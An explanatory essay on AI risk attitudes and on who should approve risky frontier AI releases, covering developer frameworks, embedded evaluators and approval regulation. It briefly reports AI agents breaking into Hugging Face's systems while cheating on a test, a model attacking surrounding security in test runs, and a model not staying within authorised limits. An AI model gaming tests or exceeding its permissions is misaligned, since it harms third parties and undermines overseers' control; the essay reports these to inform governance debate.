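# Risk attitudes of AI developers, regulators and the public, and who should approve risky deployments

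## Risk estimates, risk attitudes and the decision to deploy

A company that has trained a new AI model must decide whether to release it before anyone knows what effects it will have. The model may help scientists find medicines, but it may also help a criminal attack a hospital's computers, or act in ways its makers cannot control. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe release as one of a small number of "go/no-go" decisions in which a company necessarily accepts some risk. In their example, a company that deploys a system might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's help.

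The choice is hardest for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. On 30 November 2026 one of them, Anthropic, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company may extend it if the safety work has not gone far enough by January. In this case the developer itself was the approval authority, meaning the person or body whose consent a release needs.

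People who disagree about whether to deploy an AI system may have different estimates of how likely a disaster is, or they may share an estimate but differ in how much risk they would accept. More evidence can settle the first kind of disagreement but may not help with the second, so the two need separate terms.

### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical meanings of "risk", including an unwanted event, the probability of that event, and the probability multiplied by a measure of severity. Here the word means likelihood and severity taken together, as it does for Koessler and colleagues.

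A *risk estimate* is someone's belief about how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. For example, an engineer might estimate a 1% chance that a model will enable an attack that kills 1,000 people, which amounts to ten expected deaths. The estimate may be wrong, and evidence can correct it. The estimate alone does not determine whether ten expected deaths are too many.

*Risk perception* is how risky something seems to a person, as measured by surveys. A respondent who ticks "very risky" may be thinking of a likely small harm or an unlikely enormous one, or may dislike the idea of a machine that nobody controls. Psychologists in the 1970s often treated such answers as estimates of the objective risk. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* disputes that comparing the answers with the objective risk captures everything essential, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the word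 "perception" misleading because the answers reflect attitudes and expectations, including feelings about control and about tampering with nature. A high survey score is therefore weak evidence that the respondent thinks harm is likely.

*Risk attitude* is how a person ranks a gamble against a sure outcome, given fixed probabilities and outcomes. Someone who takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100 shows a cautious attitude, whatever they believe about AI. *Risk tolerance* is the most risk a person or body would accept for a stated benefit. A patient might accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of death from an operation that would restore her sight but refuse the same chance for a cosmetic operation, because the benefit differs even though her risk attitude is the same.

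*Ambiguity aversion* is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins a prize, and also when black wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can justify both preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people almost never know probabilities for certain outside dice and coins, and Koessler and colleagues call present estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. An honest estimate for a new model may be a range, say 0.1% to 5%, and two people who agree on the range can still make different decisions if one acts on the middle of it and the other on the top. Ambiguity aversion is different from disliking gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022)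 likewise lists imprecise probabilities and risk aversion as separate challenges to the standard theory of rational choice.

*Imposed risk* is risk that falls on people who did not agree to it. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts the hazard of a liquefied natural gas facility, which its neighbours mostly did not choose, with the hazard of a fatty diet, which people choose more freely. AI systems produce both kinds of risk. A person who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice had some choice in taking the risk, whereas a patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack had none. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, observes that an unqualified right against imposed risk would drastically restrict everyone's freedom of action, because almost everything people do puts others at some risk. He also denies that a morality of rights can treat such risks as generally unobjectionable.

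### Risk aversion in one gamble

Suppose a fair coin pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, for an average payout of $50. Economists describe how a person values this gamble with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. If the utility of x dollars is the square root of x, the function is concave, meaning that its curve flattens as it rises. The first $50 adds about 7.07 units of utility, and the second $50 adds only 2.93.

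The expected utility of the coin flip is ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. A sure $25 has the same utility, since √25 = 5, so the person would value it exactly as much as the gamble. This amount is their *certainty equivalent*. They would give up $25 of the gamble's $50 average payout to avoid the uncertainty.

Someone whose utility rises in a straight line has a certainty equivalent of $50 and is risk neutral. Someone whose utility is the square of x would need about $71 to give up the flip and is risk seeking. All three people believe the coin is fair.

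Philosophers dispute whether curved utility is the right explanation of caution. In standard expected utility theory, a choice depends only on utilities and probabilities, so caution must come from the shape of the utility function. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, holds that rational choice has a third component, the person's attitude to risk. On her approach, a person can value every dollar equally and still give the better outcome less weight than its probability. If a 50% chance of the $100 gets a weight of only 0.25 (the probability squared), the coin flip is again worth $25. An official's refusal to approve a model therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether the official regards a catastrophe as immensely bad or gives extra weight to the worst case because it is the worst.

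A person's attitude to risk can also depend on whether they see the outcomes as gains or losses. Most people prefer a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, but prefer an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. A company that sees holding back a model as certain to lose it ground to rivals might take a gamble that it would decline if it felt secure.

### The rule for approval

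A person approves a release when p, the probability of harm they estimate, is below p*, the highest probability they would accept.

The limit p* depends on the benefits, the severity of the harm, the person's risk attitude and who bears the harm. Suppose a release brings a benefit B if it goes well and a loss H if it goes badly. The average result is (1 − p)B − pH, which is above zero as long as p is below B/(B + H). For a risk-neutral person, that fraction is p*. It is 1% if the harm is 99 times as large as the benefit, and 0.1% if the harm is 999 times as large.

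Risk aversion lowers the highest probability of a bad outcome that a person will accept. For example, a person with wealth of 100 might be offered a gamble that would leave them with 110 after a good outcome and 20 after a bad one. If they are risk-neutral, they will accept a chance of the bad outcome of up to 10/90, or about 11.1%. With the square-root utility used above, the limit is (√110 − √100)/(√110 − √20), or about 8.1%.

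How benefits and harms are divided can matter more than risk attitude. If the harm is again 99 times the benefit, but a company collects the whole benefit and bears only a tenth of the harm, the highest probability of harm it would accept (its p*) rises from 1% to about 9.2%. Bystanders who bear the rest of the harm and gain nothing have a p* of zero. Everyone in this example is risk neutral, so it would be a mistake to infer boldness from a high p*.

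Now take four people who must decide about the same model.

| Person | Estimate p | Limit p* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1% | 0.5% | Refuses |
| Ben | 1% | 5% | Approves |
| Carl | 0.1% | 1% | Approves |
| Dana | 10% | 1% | Refuses |

Ada and Ben agree about the facts but disagree about release because they tolerate different levels of risk. Carl and Dana have the same tolerance but disagree about the facts, so a test they both trusted could settle their disagreement. Such a test wouldn't settle Ada and Ben's, but better safeguards might if they reduced the risk to below 0.5%.

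This last possibility is central to Amodei's position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their systems, and that the right choices can make it "very small", though never zero. He rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. So p applies to a particular model with particular safeguards at a particular time, and "not yet" is a sensible answer to whether to deploy it. Koessler and colleagues describe the same practice in other industries, where a company whose risk estimate is above the limit adds safety measures and estimates again.

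Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed with Amodei's essay the day after it appeared, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He takes Amodei to believe that a slowdown within the United States could probably make the risk very small. Lifland thinks that making it that small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Both men want a very small risk, and they appear to disagree about p. But neither puts a number on "very small", so they could easily differ on p* as well.

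They also disagree about how much would be lost by waiting, and the rule has to take that loss into account. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that not building AI would forgo its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Withholding a finished model also carries risk, because its developer may keep using it internally. p should therefore include only the risk that release adds to what would exist anyway, as the 0.01% in the biological weapons example does.

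Some apparent disagreements about p are disagreements about standards of proof. Scientists require strong evidence before they accept that an effect exists, but weaker evidence can justify a precaution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an airline that should delay a flight if it has an unconfirmed suspicion of a serious engine defect. Similarly, a researcher who reports no proof that a model helps weapon-makers and an official who holds back the same model may both put the chance that it does at 2%.

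### Developers, regulators and the public

"Developers" includes at least three groups: academic AI researchers, laboratory staff and company heads. A university researcher may know the field well but have no say in any release, so a survey of academics is poor evidence of what risks a chief executive would accept. Staff and executives also disagree. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety. People who speak to reporters may well be more worried than their colleagues, so the report is evidence that a split exists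 but not of how large it is. Some employees have dissented publicly. Nolan describes several prominent safety researchers who have broken with Anthropic, and a former employee who spoke at a protest outside its offices.

Regulators are a mixed group too. Legislators write general rules and face voters, while agency officials apply those rules to particular systems and may take the blame for a particular failure. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei wants legislators to require testing by government agencies or by outside organisations that those agencies license. A legislator could favour strict testing in general while an official passes most of the models tested.

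The public includes people who use AI every day, people who fear for their jobs, and people in other countries who have no vote where the developer is based. Since Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, it also includes the company's outside shareholders. Faster deployment is not necessarily in their interest. ABC News reports that the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the delay, although many factors affect a share price on any given day.

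### Four views on who sets the limit

Shrader-Frechette asks who should evaluate risk, and by which rules. For AI there are four main answers. One is that developers should decide, since they know their systems best. Another is that regulators should, since they can bind every company at once. On the democratic view, the public should set the limit on risk because it would bear much of the harm. On the analytical view, the limit should come from comparing harms and benefits. The result may be a risk threshold (a stated limit on likelihood and severity) or a capability threshold (a stated model ability that triggers safeguards or stops a release).

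People sometimes favour giving the power to a group other than their own. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* quoted Amodei, the head of a frontier developer, calling for binding regulation under which the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". Koessler and colleagues, who advocate risk thresholds, say that regulators are the most legitimate people to define them.

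## The view that developers should decide

The case for letting developers decide starts with the fact that a company knows what its new model can do before anyone outside does. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale of dangerous cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the evidence had come in over the previous few days, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. To repeat such tests, a government agency would need access to the unreleased model, the computing power to run it and staff who could interpret the results.

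Some of what a developer knows is also hard to share. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that parts of its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other parts, such as details of its training, are commercially sensitive.

Developers can act quickly when they find a problem. Most frontier models run on computers under the developer's control, so the company can narrow what a model does, or withdraw it, without recalling anything from customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that in the company's internal checks, an alert should go out within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging worrying activity, and staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. A licensing agency would struggle to act that fast. But the argument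 fails for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) a company has published, since nobody can withdraw copies that other people have downloaded.

A developer that releases a dangerous model can also expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it has a reason to be careful before any official steps in. Developers have already taken some expensive precautions. OpenAI reported that its security work that summer caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

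If a careful company has to wait for permission while a careless rival does not, the rival's model may reach the public first, and the wait will have protected nobody. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. This reasoning fits a definition of p that counts only the risk a release adds, because a second hacking tool adds less danger than the first. But this provision sets no minimum level of safeguards, so several companies that each promise to stay safer than the least careful one could all end up only slightly safer than it.

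Governments are slow by comparison. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A supporter of developer control could use the same comparison, though Amodei himself wants government to be able to block dangerous models.

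### The cost of waiting

Supporters of *permissionless innovation* also argue that restricting new technologies by default leaves people worse off. Adam Thierer, who popularised the term in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless whoever wants to stop them can prove the need. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they appear, and that policies based on worst-case scenarios also prevent the best outcomes. The losses from delay are easy to overlook because the people affected, such as patients whom an earlier medicine would have saved, can't be identified.

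Some invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose a model would save 100 lives a month by helping doctors with diagnosis, so a six-month delay would lose 600 lives. If the developer uses those months to cut the chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people from 1% to 0.5%, that saves 500 lives on average, fewer than the delay loses. Cutting the chance to 0.1% would save 900 on average, which would justify the delay. So the value of waiting depends on what the developer can fix in the meantime, and the developer is usually the best judge of that.

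Cybersecurity offers a real example, though without a death toll. In November 2026 OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports the company's claim that its researchers had already used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated as high severity, and to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla has begun to release fixes. Every month without such a tool leaves those flaws open to anyone else who finds them, though an attacker with the same model could have found them too.

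Thierer allows an exception where someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Much of the argument about frontier models is over whether this exception applies, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Critics therefore have a harder burden of proof to meet than they would for a simpler product, such as a new bicycle.

### Who signs off a release

OpenAI's framework sets out the route to a release in some detail.

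1. Staff run automated tests on the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first, including tests by outsiders. At the "High" threshold a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and at "Critical" it opens a route with no precedent.
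3. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways in which severe harm could come about, the protection against each, and the risk that remains.
4. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It then recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf.
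6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

OpenAI's chief executive therefore has the authority to approve deployments. The company's leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which in the framework's wording has no power to "filibuster". Release does not require the board's consent, though the board can reverse a decision. That power is valuable while the model stays on OpenAI's computers, but a reversal cannot take back an attack method that a user has already obtained.

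The framework covers "severe harm", defined as a disaster that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from one incident. It requires the company to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might make that justification lapse. Neither document states a probability of disaster that OpenAI would accept, so although the chief executive can refuse a release because p is too high, outsiders can't tell from them what p*, the limit for p, is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, calls the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but underspecified, and complains that its passages on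 safeguards generally don't state how sure the company must be that they work.

The people who assess risks can also change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, a month before the Astra announcement. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, adds reviews before the final one. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions at each stage, so its review is not guaranteed.

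Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model, based on internal reports on its capabilities and safeguards. Before releasing it, they had to share their decision and the reports with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The policy did not explicitly give either body a vote on the release. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular Risk Reports, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has since reviewed several of them.

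Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* gives the decision to an internal committee. When a model reaches one of the framework's "critical capability levels", staff prepare a safety case, and the committee must find it adequate before the model becomes generally available. This spreads responsibility more widely than OpenAI's procedure does, but the committee's members still work for the company that wants to sell the model.

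### Astra and its successor

The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development when a model reaches the Critical level, until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI wrote this rule in April 2025, it had neither a Critical model nor a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before it needed the standard.

In July 2026, a few weeks before the Astra announcement, other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet new security controls. On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for deployment, and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The framework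 was out of date by then. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of it dated from 2023, and OpenAI described the revision as work in progress.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold but that its safeguards were good enough for release. It launched the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

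In the 27 days between the first public warning and the release, OpenAI worked out its requirements for Critical models, applied them to its first such model and approved the model. The company can fairly answer that the rule required a halt only until it had specified suitable safeguards, which it did. Still, the requirements were a weak check on the release because OpenAI wrote them while it was deciding whether to release the model.

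OpenAI published some of its evidence. In tests where people or programs tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These results support a lower p for Astra than for a model with the same skills and Sol's behaviour. But OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and chose which to publish, and a model that behaves well in one test may not do so in a different situation.

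The release was also partial. At first, only a small group of testers got Astra's advanced cyber capabilities, with wider access for defenders to follow. Other users got a model with extra checks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these checks could wrongly slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A developer can adjust a release like this from week to week much more easily than an agency that has to issue a licence, which is one of the better arguments for the developers' view.

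OpenAI decided differently about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the model's October release because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. In November OpenAI said it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI found the fault itself and gave up the planned release although no law required it to. The case would be more informative if outsiders knew how bad the test results were, since a company with a very high p* would also hold back a model that had failed badly enough.

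### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy went beyond case-by-case judgement by committing the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. Anthropic removed that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

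This repeats the argument about rivals, that a careful company that stops while others are close behind may lose its influence over how the industry develops without making anyone safer. But the old pledge was useful because it did not depend on the competition. It now no longer holds in a close race, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November anyway. Outsiders can welcome the decision, but they could not have relied on the company to make it.

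### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have offered one answer to the complaint that they assess their own work. In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work within a company with access comparable to an employee's. They could watch training, question staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

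Evaluators had usually seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do damage while the company is still training it or using it internally, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and habits, which a test of the finished model does not reveal. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The Hugging Face example is still hard to dismiss, because testing the finished model before its public release could not have prevented the break-in.

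On 29 September the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Trump praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The article adds that it was still unsettled in October who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see and whom they would report to.

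Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had also begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. This arrangement looks closer to what the letter asked for, since METR is a nonprofit.

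OpenAI took longer. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

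The terms for Apollo show what he means. Six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers can at least learn where the gaps are.

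Good evaluators can make a company's estimate of p, the chance of disaster, more trustworthy, but they have no say in setting p*, the highest chance considered acceptable. If METR reported a 2% chance of disaster and OpenAI's chief executive thought 2% was acceptable, the release could go ahead.

### Private gain and public harm

Critics of the developers' view mostly accept that developers know the most, but object to their incentives. A company gets much of the gain from a release, while a patient in a hacked hospital gets none and may be badly hurt. Formosa Deportiva reports a comparison between letting developers decide and letting drug companies sell medicines without regulatory clearance.

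Developers reply that they suffer too when things go wrong, which is true up to a point. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can lose at most a tenth of that sum. As in the earlier example, a company that bears only a tenth of the harm will accept about nine times the risk it would if it bore all of it. Lawsuits and lost customers are therefore good protection against moderate harms but not against enormous ones.

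Developers can also point to what they gave up in 2026. For example, OpenAI gave up two weeks of training and the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic gave up its new models. These decisions are evidence against the claim that developers will release anything that sells. But some of them followed embarrassing incidents, and a company worried only about its reputation might have made the same choices.

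The argument from knowledge is also incomplete, because a developer's expertise is a reason to trust its estimate of p but gives it no special standing to choose p* for other people. A surgeon knows the odds of an operation far better than the patient, but the patient decides whether to accept them. A developer might answer that nobody can ask eight billion people for consent, and that every carmaker and restaurant imposes some risk on strangers without holding a vote.

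That answer is convincing for harms that a company can notice, reverse and pay for, such as a chatbot's bad tax advice. It is much less convincing for an engineered pandemic, where no one could withdraw the product or compensate the dead. Several companies are also deciding separately, which makes the problem worse because the one with the most optimistic estimate will tend to release first. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

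## The view that regulators should decide

A government agency would have to count harms that a developer has little reason to count. In the earlier example, a company that bore a tenth of the harm would accept up to a 9.2% chance of disaster, but an agency that included everyone's losses would accept at most 1%. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for government approval of frontier models, calls this a market failure and describes direct government regulation as the main way to correct it.

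An agency can also hold rivals to one standard. Suppose a month of extra testing would save each of two developers $100 million by preventing accidents. The testing costs each developer $50 million if both do it, but $500 million if its rival uses the month to launch first. Each would test if it were sure the other would too, and a rule that binds both would provide that assurance. The rule would also set a minimum level of safeguards, which OpenAI's clause about careless rivals lacks.

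*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes self-regulation as an important first step that is unlikely to be enough. The paper's 24 contributors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so this is partly the industry's view. The argument only works for companies that regulators can punish. An American rule, for example, would do little about a developer abroad that publishes its model's weights.

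Supporters also point out that an agency is legally accountable. A legislature grants its powers and can withdraw them, and a company that is refused approval can usually go to court. If an AI company's chief executive decides that a risk is acceptable, people whose local hospital could lose its records in an AI-assisted attack have no comparable way to challenge that decision.

### How approval regulation works

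Under *approval regulation*, a company may not sell a product until a regulator has agreed, based on experiments, that it is safe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines this way. *Certified Safe* recounts how the FDA got this power. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and amendments in 1962 also required trials of whether the drug worked.

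Approval regulation gives companies a financial reason to test their products. Suppose a company expects $100 million in profit from a product, and a $5 million test has a 10% chance of revealing a fault that would stop sales. If the company can sell without the test and has no fear of lawsuits, it expects to earn more by skipping it. If approval requires the test, the company earns nothing without it and can expect $85 million with it, which is 90% of $100 million minus the $5 million cost. So the company runs the test, and the public learns something it otherwise would not have.

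Approval regulation also reverses the burden of proof that Thierer would place on critics of a technology. This can change the decision even when everyone agrees on the facts and on how much risk to accept. Suppose the evidence on a new model shows only that the chance of disaster is between 0.1% and 5%, and everyone agrees that the limit is 1%. The company may release the model if critics have to prove danger, but it must wait for better evidence or better safeguards if it has to prove safety.

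*Certified Safe* proposes a procedure for frontier AI based on the one that the US Federal Aviation Administration uses for new aircraft designs. A developer would need permission before training any model with more than a set amount of computation. To get permission, it would have to describe the model, predict its abilities and show that it could protect the model from theft. During training, the agency and the developer would draw up a list of requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to test each one. The developer would then run the experiments, and the agency would check the results. Approval would come with conditions on how the developer could deploy the model and what it had to monitor afterwards.

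Anderljung and colleagues are more cautious about licences. In 2023 they thought that licensing the models then available could burden developers more than the risk justified. They favoured licences only for activities where evidence suggested a potential for large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had reached the Critical level is some evidence that the first condition now holds.

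Their scheme also allows models to be released with conditions. A model whose risks remain uncertain might be released under close monitoring for, say, 12 months. If a model had some dangerous uses and many safe ones, its developer might have to check customers' identities or block certain applications. A model would stay unreleased only if it had severe risks that its developer could not reduce with enough confidence.

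### How far a model resembles a drug

The comparison with drugs and aircraft partly holds. Frontier models also go through distinct stages of design, expensive development, testing and sale, which gives an agency natural points to step in. Few companies can afford to build them, which keeps the number of applications down. The maker of a drug or a model also knows much more about it than any official does, and compulsory testing addresses that problem.

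But a drug is a more clearly defined product than an AI model. Patients take the same pill that was tested in the trial, whereas a developer may retrain a model after release, connect it to new tools or change its safeguards. OpenAI released Astra to different users with different restrictions, so there was more than one product to approve from the start. An agency would have to approve a particular combination of model, safeguards and users, and decide which later changes were large enough to need a new application.

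Drug trials also have measurable endpoints, such as whether the infection clears or the patient dies. For AI, it is hard even to list everything the developer should have to show. *Certified Safe* counts this among the most troubling obstacles, citing Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024). The developer would then need an experiment that could establish each item. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described the available tests as early-stage and too dependent on the evaluator's judgement.

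Regulators would find it harder to estimate risk from tests of an AI model than from a drug trial. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none die from it, researchers can be 95% confident that it kills fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar patients. This works because the people in the trial resemble the people who will take the drug. If a model refuses 3,000 dangerous requests in testing, the result does not support a similar estimate of how often attackers will succeed, because they will look for requests that nobody tried.

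A drug company can test its product on volunteers, who accept the risk and bear most of it. Nobody can test whether a model helps terrorists by giving it to terrorists, and the victims would not be volunteers. Developers can instead use simulations, or release a model in stages to a growing number of vetted customers, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber capabilities. A staged release resembles the phases of a drug trial, but vetted customers are the people least likely to misuse the model.

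The largest difference is that an unapproved drug in a warehouse harms nobody, while an unreleased model can do damage if it is stolen or, as in the Hugging Face break-in, during a test. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest that developing a model may need a licence as well as releasing one. They give two precedents. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register and accept inspections. These are better comparisons than the FDA's approval of a finished drug. Licensing development would also require the agency to watch a company's daily work, and a company could still hide what it used internally, which *Certified Safe* lists among the main problems of enforcement.

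### What the law allows

None of the main laws on frontier AI in Europe or the American states requires an official to approve a model before its release.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials the most power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the test for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations meets this test. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, examine the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and call on the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

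According to *Certified Safe*, a regulator that can force a recall is an approval regulator "in all but name", because it controls releases in practice. That is partly right, since a developer that fears a recall has good reason to consult the Commission before launch. But the developer can still launch without an answer, and the Commission then has to find the problem. A recall also cannot undo an attack that has already happened.

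New York's RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. By the time they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

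The Act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. Unlike a licensing requirement, this clause would not let an official stop a model they thought dangerous. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and a company that fails to file it risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

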